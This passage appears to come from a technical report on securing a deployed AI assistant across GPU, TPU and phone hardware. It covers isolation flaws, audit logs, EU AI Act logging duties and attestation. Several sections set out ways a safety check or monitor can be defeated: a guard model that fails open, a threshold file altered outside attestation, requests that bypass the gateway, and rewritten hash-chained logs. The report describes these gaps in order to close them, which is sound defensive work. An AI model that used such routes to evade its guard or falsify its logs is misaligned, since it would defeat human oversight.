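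The known flaws in partitioning seem milder. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23285* (2025) describes an error in the vGPU manager that let a virtual machine reach resources meant for the whole GPU. *CVE-2026-24197* (2026), from Croatia's national computer emergency team, CERT.hr, describes a flaw in MIG that could corrupt data or hang the GPU when the partitions are changed. Both advisories list denial of service as the likely result, and the MIG flaw is scored as causing no loss of confidentiality. Denial of service can still weaken a safety check. If the guard model runs on one partition and another team's job hangs the GPU, the guard returns no verdicts, and a gateway that fails open lets every request through.

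NVIDIA appears in these advisories more often than other vendors, but its products are widespread and attract many researchers, so this doesn't show that its GPUs are the least secure. NCC Group based its threat model for AI chips on GPUs and assumed that TPUs and NPUs would have similar weaknesses because they communicate with the rest of the machine in similar ways. A lack of published flaws in TPUs would be weak evidence that they isolate programs better than GPUs do.

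Operators benefit from installing updates promptly. AMD's May 2026 bulletin on flaws in its graphics and accelerator products lists several fixes for the MI210 that date from September 2025 (AMD, 2026). An operator that installed those updates promptly was protected against the flaws they fix about eight months before the bulletin came out.

The operator has to repeat the release tests before using a new driver. If the driver fixes a known security flaw and the tests take three days, every server keeps the flaw for three more days. The operator can reduce the delay by preparing a shorter set of tests for urgent security updates, installing the update on a few machines first, and completing the full tests afterwards. Until the update is in place, the operator can keep other teams' jobs off the assistant's machines.

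### Debugging and administrator access

If a GPU overheats or stops responding, an administrator has to bypass the normal rules to inspect it while the assistant is still using it. Kubernetes allows this through a setting called admin access, which is on by default from version 1.36. It lets a claim reach devices that already belong to other jobs, and the scheduler skips its usual allocation checks.

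Kubernetes' *KEP-5018* (2025), the design document for admin access, restricts the feature to namespaces with a special label. Anyone who is allowed to create claims in such a namespace can use it, so the right to add the label is a powerful permission. The label covers every type of device, including GPUs and TPUs. Switching the feature off doesn't affect jobs already running with admin access, so an operator has to delete those jobs to end their access.

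The design assumes that administrators will only read from a device, to monitor it or diagnose faults, but each vendor's driver determines which additional rights an administrator gets. The same request could give read-only access on one accelerator and permission to change settings or data on another. The operator would have to test which rights each installed driver grants.

Debuggers and profilers, which record what a program does while it runs, raise a similar problem. An engineer who attaches a debugger to the inference engine may be able to read customers' text and the weights from memory, even without permission to call the model or download the file. Google Cloud offers machines that encrypt memory in use, including on GPUs and TPUs, but says this doesn't protect against authorised users with access to the machine. It advises operators to restrict remote logins, command-line access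 to containers and debugging on the machine itself. The assistant's operators could reasonably require a second person's approval and an end time for each debugging session, and use test prompts whenever these reproduce the fault.

### Does one policy file give one level of protection?

A policy file can produce the same decisions on every accelerator without providing the same protection. Suppose the file says that no other program may read the assistant's data. In January 2024, the LeftoverLocals vulnerability would have let a program in a separate container break this rule on an affected AMD GPU, but not on an NVIDIA GPU. Today, whether the rule holds on that AMD GPU can depend on a driver setting that the policy file doesn't mention.

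The table gives the main rules for the assistant, what enforces each one, and where the gaps are.

| Rule | GPU cluster | Cloud TPUs | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved programs may use the accelerator | Kubernetes, then NVIDIA's driver. Gap: containers with administrator rights | Kubernetes, then Google's driver. Gap: the same | The phone's operating system. Gap: other apps use the same chip |
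| Only the assistant may load the weights | Storage permissions. Gap: staff with access to the machine | The same permissions. Gap: the same | The app's private storage. Gap: an owner who takes full control of the phone |
| Only customers may call the model | Gateway. Gap: direct connections to the engine | The same gateway. Gap: the same | The app's login. Gap: no gateway when offline |
| The model may use only approved tools and networks | Tool code and network rules. Gap: a tool with its own route to the internet | The same code and rules. Gap: the same | Tool code in the app. Gap: no control over the phone's network |
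| No other program may read the assistant's data | Whole GPUs or partitions. Gap: driver flaws | Whole TPUs. Gap: little published testing | The chip maker's driver. Gap: phones without the latest fixes |

The operator can close some of these gaps in the data centre with a more specific policy. A rule could require a minimum driver version and, on any AMD GPUs the operator adds, the protective mode. The scheduler would then skip machines that don't qualify. This relies on accurate information from the driver, and the Kubernetes project warns that the device status in a claim is only as accurate as the driver that reports it, so the operator needs attestation to prove what a machine is running.

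Giving the assistant whole accelerators on its own machines makes the protection less dependent on the vendor. Google Cloud recommends dedicated groups of machines to separate customers when a provider serves several organisations. The drawback is that the operator pays for idle capacity. A guard model that uses 30% of a GPU's time leaves 70% unused unless the operator finds other work with the same level of trust, such as a second guard.

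The operator should also try forbidden actions on each platform, because comparing policy files won't show whether the enforcement works. A test account without permission should try to load the weights, call the engine without going through the gateway, claim a production device and send data to an outside address. All four attempts should fail on both the GPU and the TPU machines, and the operator should repeat the test after every change to a driver, container tool or policy. The test can reveal a missing rule or an open route, but it won't find an unknown flaw in a driver.

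The phone needs a separate policy, because Kubernetes and the company's storage and network rules don't apply there. LeftoverLocals affected GPUs from Apple and Qualcomm, which both supply phone chips. The operator can't install firmware on a customer's phone, but its app can check the operating system version and block the local model if important security updates are missing. A customer with an older phone would then have to use the data-centre model, which works only with a connection.

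## Audit logs that can be compared across platforms

If a customer reports that the assistant refused a request on one platform and helped with it on another, the operator needs audit logs that show whether the model, the settings, a safety check or a permission differed. It also needs a way to tell whether anyone has altered the logs.

An audit log has to record every decision, and the operator has to keep it for months and limit who can read it. Operators also keep performance telemetry and debugging traces, but neither can replace an audit log. Performance telemetry is a series of regular measurements, such as temperature, memory use and response time. It helps engineers keep the servers running, and losing one reading in 100 does little harm. A debugging trace follows a single request through the software in detail, and may contain the customer's text. Traces are bulky, so engineers often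 keep only a sample. If they keep one in 100, they will probably have no trace of a request that a customer disputes.

### What each record needs

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* lists nine kinds of information to record, including the user, the model version, the guardrail settings and any tool calls. The list would suit an operator with one platform, but it leaves out the engine, the number format and the chip, which an operator needs when comparing platforms. Engineers may not record these details unless someone asks them to. Pape and colleagues analysed 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that researchers rarely report the software that ran their models.

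| Fields | What an investigator can't establish without them |
|---|---|
| Request number and a pseudonym for the user | Whether two records concern the same request or person |
| Model name and a hash of the weights | Whether both platforms loaded the same model |
| Number format of weights and activations | Whether one platform ran a quantised copy |
| Engine, compiler and driver versions, and chip type | Whether the problem began with an update or a move to other hardware |
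| Temperature, top-p, penalties and random seed | Whether settings explain the different answers |
| Version, score, threshold and verdict of each check | Whether the check or only its threshold differed |
| Policy version and decision for each permission | Why a tool call went ahead |
| Time, with time zone, and a running number | What happened first |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so two platforms with matching hashes have almost certainly loaded identical files. Different hashes don't prove that the weights differ, because a GPU engine and a TPU engine may store the same weights in different layouts. The operator should therefore record hashes of both the developer's original file and the file that the engine loaded. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell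 auditors to verify that developers sign their weights, track versions and validate the files before deployment, which gives the original hash a reliable source.

Most details of a platform change only when engineers update it, so the operator can write them once in a build record and put the build number in each log entry.

Here are two possible records of the tenancy request, one from the GPU platform and one from a phone without a connection:

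| Field | GPU platform | Phone, offline |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 70192, from the gateway | Local number 418; no gateway number |
| User | u-58c1, confirmed by the gateway | u-58c1, from the last login |
| Time | 2026-10-05T14:03:07.412Z | 2026-10-05T14:03:09Z, by the phone's own clock |
| Model | 27 billion weights, hash 9c41… | 4 billion weights, hash e07b… |
| Number format | BF16 | INT4 weights, 16-bit activations |
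| Software | Build G-31, which lists the engine, compiler and driver | App build P-12; driver version unavailable |
| Chip | NVIDIA H100 | Phone model known; processor used for each operation unavailable |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, seed 8812 | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, seed 204 |
| Guard model | Version 5, score 0.02, threshold 0.90, allowed | Phone version 2, score 0.05, threshold 0.80, allowed |
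| Permissions | Policy 17: file search allowed; email allowed after the user confirmed | Policy 15, the last copy received: same decisions; email not yet sent |

The phone can't fill every field. An app may not be able to determine the driver version, or whether the CPU, GPU or NPU did a particular calculation. The phone's owner can change its clock, so the running number is better evidence of the order of events than the timestamp. The two guard scores come from different models, so 0.05 on the phone doesn't indicate a riskier request than 0.02 on the GPU platform.

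When a log field is empty, the log should record the reason, such as "no gateway", "the operating system does not report this" or "the guard returned no verdict". A blank would hide which of these applied. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a missing verdict would qualify.

### Detecting changes to a log

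After an incident, someone with access to the log might change "allowed" to "blocked". A hash chain can reveal this. For each new record, the logging software computes

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the record, h_{i−1} is the hash stored with the previous record, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

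Each hash depends on every record before it. If someone edits record 40 in a log of 100, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets a value for h_40 that doesn't match the stored one. Deleting a record from the middle, inserting one or swapping two also causes a mismatch.

An intruder who can write to the whole log can get round this by editing record 40 and recomputing every hash from h_40 to h_100. The altered chain is consistent, and even for a million records this takes only seconds. The intruder could also cut off the last 20 records, because the first 80 form a valid chain on their own. The operator therefore has to store the latest hash where the people who run the log can't change it, for instance with an outside auditor. The last hash in the intruder's version will not match the stored one.

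Records written since the last stored hash can still be rewritten. At a million requests a day, an operator that sends out a hash every hour leaves up to about 42,000 records exposed. Sending one every minute reduces that number to about 700 and adds almost no data, since each hash is 32 bytes.

A chain can't reveal events that the software never recorded. If an engineer bypasses the gateway and sends a request directly to a TPU server, the gateway's chain has no gap. The operator can look for such requests by comparing the engines' request count with the gateway's. If the engines handled 1,000,212 requests and the gateway logged 1,000,000, then 212 requests probably bypassed the gateway.

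A hash chain also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the first record lists build 14 when the server had loaded build 15, every later hash will still be correct, and the chain will protect the false entry from later changes as well as it protects true ones. CEN's draft defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", and a hash chain can't guarantee that a log is accurate or complete.

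### What accelerators report

Measurements from the accelerator can help explain an entry in the audit log. If the guard model timed out at 14:03, readings from that minute may show that its chip was overloaded or faulty. The tools for taking these measurements are nvidia-smi and Data Center GPU Manager for NVIDIA, amd-smi for AMD, tpu-info and the Cloud Monitoring service for Google, and neuron-monitor for Amazon's Trainium. All four vendors' tools report how busy a chip is and how much memory is in use, but their figures are not directly comparable.

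In nvidia-smi, GPU utilisation is the share of time in which at least one kernel was running, so a kernel that occupies a small part of the chip can produce a reading of 100%. Google reports a similar figure, called duty cycle, and a separate one for how fully a program uses the TPU's main computing units. AMD reports the activity of the computing units and the memory controller separately, and Amazon reports a figure for each core of a chip. A dashboard that labels all of these "utilisation" could show 100% for a GPU and 40% for a TPU that are doing comparable work.

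Monitoring tools report memory in different units. The assistant's 54 gigabytes of weights are about 51,500 mebibytes in nvidia-smi, about 50.3 gibibytes in tpu-info, and 54,000,000,000 bytes in neuron-monitor. Software can convert between these units exactly, as long as the log includes the unit.

Vendors report faults in different ways. NVIDIA's driver writes numbered codes, called Xid errors, to the system's log. Code 79, for example, means the driver can no longer reach the GPU. Amazon's tool counts failed runs by type, with a separate count for numerical errors. An operator can sort the vendors' codes into shared categories such as "memory fault", but it should also keep the original code, since two faults in the same category may need different repairs.

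These tools take readings for a chip or a program rather than for each request, so the operator has to match readings to requests by device and time. This works only if the clocks are synchronized, and even then a reading taken every ten seconds can miss a short overload.

### Standards for log fields

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names and formats for telemetry, has been working on names for telemetry from AI systems. These are not yet stable, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists their status as "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them as of 21 August.

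Field names have changed between versions of OpenTelemetry's AI conventions. Greptime (2026), a database company that tracks the project, notes that version 1.37 replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", and that every release from then until version 1.41 changed something in the conventions. OpenTelemetry tells existing tools to keep producing the older names unless the user opts in to the new ones. An older tool on the GPU platform and a newer one on the TPU platform might therefore log the same fact under two names, and a search for either name would miss the other platform's records. The operator can avoid this by choosing one version, recording its number in each entry and translating entries that use other versions into it.

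The conventions describe calls to models and tools, so an operator will probably have to add its own fields for the weight hash, the number format and the driver. The operator will also have to turn off any trace sampling for records that belong in the audit log.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are preparing a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage and that the European draft that builds on it was out for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the final draft. The European edition is planned for publication in June 2027.

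An earlier draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), suggests that a log entry can contain a timestamp, the entry's source, a code for the event type, the data and a severity level. Organisations must choose which events to log according to risk. They must also document how precise their timestamps are, their memory and processing limits, and what the system does when the log is full. That last requirement is useful for a phone, which might overwrite old records or stop answering.

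VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the draft standard does not impose a data structure, though an annex includes a sample. Two platforms could therefore both meet the standard and still produce logs that an investigator can't compare field by field. An operator that wants comparable logs has to write its own field definitions and test them, for example by sending the same 100 requests to each platform and checking that every expected field is present and has the right meaning.

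### Can an auditor reproduce a decision?

An auditor can reproduce some parts of a decision exactly and others only approximately. Suppose the TPU platform's log has a guard score of 0.903, a threshold of 0.9 and the verdict "blocked". The auditor can confirm that 0.903 is above 0.9 and that 0.9 was the approved threshold. The auditor can also reproduce permission decisions exactly by applying the same policy version to the same facts.

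The score itself is harder to reproduce. A rerun on a GPU might give 0.897. If the release tests found that scores on the two platforms typically differ by 0.01, this difference is normal. A recorded score of 0.40 and a rerun score of 0.96 would need investigation. The auditor can also run the request 100 times in batches with different contents. If the guard blocks it 55 times, it was almost equally likely to allow or block the original request.

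Replaying a logged run exactly requires the same engine build, the same kind of chip and usually an engine mode that gives repeatable results. An operator can store its old engine builds and weights for as long as it keeps the logs, but it may not be able to restore the firmware that a cloud provider's TPUs were running six months earlier.

When exact replay is impossible, the log has to preserve what a rerun can't recover:

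- the score that the guard produced at the time, and whether it arrived before the time limit;
- the tokens that entered and left the model, because text alone can hide an extra start marker;
- the seed and sampling settings, which let a trusted machine score the finished answer token by token;
- the two highest-scoring tokens and their scores for the start of the answer.

The token scores show whether rounding could have decided a refusal. If "Sorry" and "Sure" had nearly equal scores, rounding could have tipped the choice, but if they scored 9 and 4, the cause was probably something else. Two token numbers and their scores take about 16 bytes, so logging them for the first 20 tokens adds only about 320 bytes to a record. The operator can collect the scores only if the engine exposes them.

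*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from people not exercising the oversight expected of them. For example, the record "user confirmed" shows that the customer pressed a button. To judge whether the confirmation meant anything, an investigator would also need to know whether the screen displayed the landlord's address and the attached file.

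### Privacy and storage

Storage is a small problem for decisions and a large one for the model's internal numbers. The figures below assume a million requests a day, 2,000 tokens per request and six months of storage:

| What the operator keeps | Per request | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Decision fields | 1 kilobyte | About 180 gigabytes |
| Prompts and answers | 8 kilobytes | About 1.5 terabytes |
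| One layer's activations, with 5,000 numbers per token | 20 megabytes | About 3.7 petabytes |

Storing text costs little, so privacy is the stronger reason to delete it. But an operator that stores no text can't rerun a disputed request. Restricting access to the text also makes faults harder to trace, as Anthropic's engineers found when they were tracing their three faults. Even without the text, a log can be sensitive if, for example, an entry shows that a customer's request scored 0.96 on a check for attempts to track former partners.

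If an operator keeps text only for blocked requests, an auditor can find harmless requests that the guard blocked by mistake, but not harmful ones it let through. A random sample of all requests lets the auditor look for both. With a 1% sample of a million requests a day, the operator keeps 10,000, and a fault that affects 0.8% of traffic would appear in about 80 of them. The best compromise is probably to keep the decision fields for every request and, for a shorter time, the encrypted text of the random sample, of blocked requests and of requests that led to an action such as sending an email.

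Deleting text can conflict with a hash chain, because removing part of a record changes its hash. The operator can avoid this by putting only a hash of the text in the chain and storing the text elsewhere. A plain hash can still reveal a short prompt, because anyone who guesses the prompt can hash the guess and compare. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this if the operator stores the value separately and deletes it along with the text. Until the operator deletes them, a customer who has kept a copy of the conversation can also use the hash to prove what it contained.

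### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. The tenancy assistant is probably not one, but a version that employers use to sort job applications probably would be. Three articles matter here:

- Under Article 12, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, as the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out. The logs have to help with spotting risks and substantial modifications, with monitoring after sale and with monitoring in use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features have further minimum requirements.
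- Article 19 covers providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name. They must keep the logs for at least six months, so far as these are under their control, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* explains. Other laws, particularly on personal data, can change this period.
- Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to keep logs for at least six months too. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an industrial company's working guide to the Act, lists this duty.

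These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

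None of the three articles mentions chips, drivers or number formats. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record and leaves this to the provider's risk assessment. The Act requires the technical documentation to describe the intended hardware, but the provider writes this documentation in advance, so it can't show which platform handled a particular request.

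Providers may still need hardware fields to meet the Act's broader aims. Under CEN's draft, traceability in Article 12 means being able to reconstruct "a sufficient account" of how the system functioned, so that an authority can verify that it matched the version on the market. This does not require exact replay. But if a provider tested its system in BF16 on GPUs and later served an INT4 copy on other chips, a log without the platform and number format might not be sufficient. This change could also be a substantial modification if the original assessment had not planned for it and it affected compliance. The draft also bases the storage period on the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it, which may take much longer than six months.

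The duty to keep logs is weakest on an offline phone. A log stored only on a customer's device may not be under the provider's control, and the Act does not treat a person who uses the system privately as a deployer. The system would still have to be able to record events, but perhaps nobody would have to keep the records.

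## Attestation: proving what a machine is running

An operator who allows the assistant's weights to load only on approved builds has to know which build a server is running. The server's own report could be wrong, because an intruder may have altered the server or an engineer may have installed a new build without updating the file that holds the build number. A message that the guard model is switched on could be wrong for similar reasons.

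With attestation, the operator relies on a statement signed by the server's hardware. The processor computes hashes of the software as it loads, and a protected part of the chip signs them with a key that ordinary software can't read. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, usually cited as RFC 9334, gives names to the parties:

- The attester is the machine that has to prove its state. It produces evidence about itself.
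- The verifier judges the evidence against a policy and issues an attestation result.
- The relying party uses that result to decide whether to trust the attester.

For the assistant, the attester is the server and the relying party is the service that holds the key to the model's weights. The verifier can belong to a chip maker, a cloud provider or the operator.

### From start-up to the decryption key

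The assistant would normally run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's operator can't read or alter through software. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine on the CPU, called a confidential VM. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends this protection to a GPU, but only when the GPU is used with such a CPU (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *BLUEPRINT, BOOTSTRAP, AND BRIDGE*, 2025).

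Manifold Labs rents out servers that belong to people it doesn't know, so it can't trust whoever controls the machine. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *DECENTRALIZED COMPUTE ON UNTRUSTED HARDWARE USING INTEL® TDX AND ENCRYPTED CVMs*, describe its system. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe another for Kubernetes clusters. With a combination of the two designs, one of the assistant's GPU servers would get its weights as follows:

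1. The operator encrypts the disk that holds the weights, the engine and the guard model, and gives the key to a key service. It also works out the hashes that a correct start-up should produce.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the CPU records hashes of the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the first start-up files.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The reply has to contain it, so an intruder can't resend an old report from a time when the server was sound.
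4. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and state that includes the random number. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each of these chips during manufacture. At start-up the GPU derives a separate signing key, which the identity key certifies.
5. The server's software places the GPU's report inside the CPU's report, and a key that Intel has certified signs the whole. This makes it harder to pair a good CPU report from one machine with a good GPU report from another.
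6. The verifier checks the signatures and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the GPU's certificates. It fetches NVIDIA's list of correct measurements for that driver and firmware and compares them with the report. It also compares the CPU's hashes with those from step 1.
7. If everything matches, the key service releases the key in a form that only this virtual machine can use. Otherwise the disk stays encrypted, and the server can't run the assistant at all.

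In Manifold's own system, the CPU's report alone unlocks the disk, and the combined check then runs about every 72 minutes. A server that fails the combined check gets no work.

### Evidence from several vendors

Step 6 takes constant upkeep. For each kind of hardware, the verifier needs the maker's certificates, a way to learn which ones the maker has revoked, and correct measurements for every version still in use. It also needs a policy on which versions are acceptable. An operator with three versions of CPU firmware, two of GPU firmware and two GPU drivers in service needs seven sets of measurements and has up to 12 combinations to approve or reject. It must add a new driver's measurements before installing it, or the updated servers won't get their key. After the update, it must remove the old measurements, or a server with a known security flaw will keep passing.

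Chip makers and cloud providers can do much of this work. When the security company Census Labs tried joint attestation of Intel CPUs and NVIDIA H100 GPUs on Google's cloud, it used a verification service from each chip maker. Google Cloud also runs its own verifier, which collects the hardware makers' endorsements, keeps its own reference measurements and policies, and issues results in a standard format. Google Cloud calls this the passport model because the server obtains a result and then presents it to the relying party. An operator that uses this verifier depends on Google's policies as well as on the chips. Operators can also build their own verifiers, since open-source tools can fetch reports directly from Google's confidential VMs.

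Ideally, the key service would get the same kind of answer from every hardware platform. Two drafts from the IETF, an internet standards body, would help. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) deals with the endorsements and reference measurements that a verifier needs. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2024) defines common elements for attestation results, so that one policy can cover a mix of machines and verifiers.

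Evidence in a common format can still vary in quality. Some programs read start-up measurements from a virtual security chip. On Google's Kubernetes service, they can reach this chip on machines with AMD's older SEV technology, but not on machines with SEV-SNP or TDX, according to Google Cloud's *Access vTPMs and attestation information in Confidential GKE Nodes*. A check built around the chip would therefore work on only some machines within one cloud.

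Each additional vendor adds hardware that must be genuine and up to date. According to Google Cloud, the version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute that runs on Google's cloud relies on Google's Titan security chip, Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs.

### Which chips can attest

The assistant's platforms are not equally well covered. "Unconfirmed" in the table means that an operator has to ask the vendor whether the chip has the feature.

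| Hardware | Protection of data in use | Signed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Encrypted links and a protected mode, together with a protected CPU | Report from the GPU itself |
| AMD | CPUs: confidential VMs. Accelerators: unconfirmed | CPUs: yes. Accelerators: unconfirmed |
| Intel | CPUs: confidential VMs. Accelerators: unconfirmed | CPUs: yes. Accelerators: unconfirmed |
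| Google TPUs | Memory encryption, according to Google | Firmware and workload attestation in one Google service; contents of a TPU's report unconfirmed |
| Amazon Trainium | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Phone NPUs | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; phone makers' services attest the device or the app |

On the H100, the link between CPU and GPU is encrypted, but Gu and colleagues explain that data in the GPU's own memory must be unencrypted while the GPU works on it. The GPU protects that memory by blocking access from outside. An operator therefore shouldn't read too much into the wording of Google's security guide, which describes confidential machines that extend "hardware-level memory encryption to accelerators including GPUs and TPUs". *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data on the newer Blackwell chips as encrypted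 in GPU memory too, but the paper is a study of speed, not a security audit.

Google Cloud's guide doesn't explain what a TPU's signed report would contain or whether the links between TPUs are encrypted. The clearest description is of GKE Hypercluster, a service for very large clusters that Google designed with Anthropic. In its "sealed" mode, TPUs use an enclave called Titanium Intelligence and GPUs use NVIDIA's technology. This mode attests the firmware and the workload, checks the signatures on container images, and blocks all administrators. According to a talk at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference, Kubernetes schedules jobs on an ordinary machine, which passes the sensitive work to a separate sealed one.

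Google Cloud's *GKE hypercluster* claims that this makes a model's weights "cryptographically invisible to cloud providers and platform admins alike". If so, an operator could use much the same key-release rule for its GPUs and TPUs. But the evidence for a GPU would come from NVIDIA, which certifies the chip, while the evidence for a TPU would come from Google, which designs the chip and runs the data centre that houses both. An operator that wants protection from Google should ask which of the TPU's signed statements an outsider can check.

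General statements about a cloud also leave out limits on particular machines. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes* allowed only one H100 per machine. By August, the instructions referred to a range of supported machines, but Google Cloud still limited Autopilot, its fully managed mode, to the H100.

Confidential computing on GPUs now supports workloads spread over several of them. Asad and Grunseid ran models on four and eight B200 GPUs with the links between the GPUs encrypted, and Patidar and colleagues also assign several GPUs to one confidential VM. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, wrote in April that confidential computing did not yet support such workloads, but that statement relies on a 2024 report and is out of date.

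Protecting work spread over several servers is harder. With protection on, a network card can't read a GPU's memory directly, so data has to pass through each server's CPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this detour. Ansari's broader doubt, that the technology isn't ready to attest training runs on thousands of accelerators, may therefore still be justified. This limit doesn't affect the assistant, because its 27-billion-weight model fits on one server.

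### What protection costs

Asad and Grunseid compared protected and unprotected runs on the same server, with the same disks and GPUs. They changed only the GPU's confidential mode and the type of virtual machine.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Usually under 1% of throughput |
| Four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% of throughput |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% of throughput |
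| One GPU, standard SGLang | 34% to 39% of throughput |
| Training in BF16 on eight GPUs | About 13% more time per step |

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. The cost arises at the encrypted connections. Each time the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work, protection adds about 12 microseconds. In a test with vLLM, the engine did this about 185 times for every step of text generation:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

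An unprotected step took 4.5 milliseconds and a protected one 6.8, close to what the formula predicts. Throughput fell by a third. Larger batches spread the fixed added delay over more customers, and recording the whole step as one CUDA graph removes most of it. In a synthetic test, recording the step this way cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

SGLang loses speed for a related reason. The engine normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step. With protection on, the GPU has to wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which recovered nearly all the lost speed, but standard engines did not yet include this change.

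With several GPUs, encryption also reduces the bandwidth between them by about 10% to 18%. The GPUs exchange most data while they process the prompt, so the performance loss is largest for short answers. In one series of runs on eight GPUs, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens.

Other studies found much larger slowdowns. On a single H200, Schambach and colleagues measured 63% lower throughput for Llama 3.1 8B with one request at a time and 35% lower with batches of 64. Fixed overhead has the largest effect in cases like this, where the model is small and its answers are short. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped models in and out of one H100. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31% to 41%. Loading a model is slow with protection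 on because all the weights have to pass through encryption. At the speeds that Asad and Grunseid measured on Blackwell, copying the assistant's 54 gigabytes to a GPU would take 5 to 15 seconds instead of about one.

The three studies used different chips, software and workloads, so newer hardware alone doesn't explain the lower figures. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the performance loss is small. They also did not measure how long it takes to complete attestation or start a protected machine. Their figures of 1% to 3% are best read as what a well-tuned system can achieve. An operator that switches protection on without tuning the system will probably lose more.

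Switching protection on can weaken a safety check that worked before. On standard SGLang with 64 simultaneous requests, the average time to the first word from an eight-billion-weight model rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds with protection on. If the assistant's guard model slowed down by as much, and the gateway still waited only 300 milliseconds for a verdict, a typical verdict would arrive too late. A gateway that fails open would then let most requests through unchecked, even though the server's attestation was valid.

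Protection can also change the arithmetic a GPU performs. NVIDIA disables precise timing on a protected GPU to prevent anyone from using it to infer secrets. An engine that picks its kernels by timing them can therefore choose different ones, and at least one fused kernel has to work differently. The operator should repeat the release tests with protection switched on.

### Valid attestation, failed safety check

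A valid attestation shows that genuine hardware loaded approved software. It does not show that the safety check is working, because the check can still fail in several ways.

Approved software can be faulty and still pass attestation. Anthropic itself installed the TPU configuration that made its model produce stray Thai and Chinese characters in 2025. If the company had required attestation, the configuration's hash would presumably have been on its approved list, and the servers would have passed.

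*The hash leaves out an important setting.* Suppose the guard model is on the measured disk, but the server downloads the file containing its threshold later. Someone could raise the threshold from 0.9 to 1 and switch off nearly all blocking without changing any start-up hash. Repeating the attestation every 72 minutes wouldn't necessarily help, because it may report the same start-up hashes.

*The request doesn't reach the guard.* A direct connection to the engine avoids a guard at the gateway, whatever either machine can attest.

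Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line in a confidential VM and gain full control of it. Their system therefore attests the application separately from the VM. A module in the operating system hashes the AI program as it runs and sends a signed report to the key service, which gives the decryption keys only to that program. The module's designers also disabled the functions that copy a program's memory to a file. They found no measurable slowdown beyond that of the confidential VM. Hypercluster's sealed mode instead shuts administrators out of the machine.

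The GPU and TPU guards can give different verdicts on a borderline request even if both servers have valid attestation, because attestation confirms only that each server ran the software the operator approved for it.

The operator can close some of these gaps. It can put the guard's threshold and timeout rule on the measured disk. It can also have the guard sign every verdict with a key that the key service releases only after attestation. The gateway can then withhold any answer that lacks a signed verdict, including answers to requests that skipped the guard. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the general form of this guarantee, which is a certificate that a given program produced a given output from a given input.

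Such a certificate would prove that the approved guard rated a request harmless, but the operator would still have to use test prompts to check whether the rating was right. For the main model, replay methods such as DiFR can check whether the answers match what the attested software should produce.

### Attesting a program while it runs

Hashes taken at start-up also can't reveal an attack on a program that is already running. Researchers have shown that an oversized input can overwrite part of a GPU program's memory and make it jump to code it should not run at that point. This attack doesn't change the program's file, so the file's hash stays the same.

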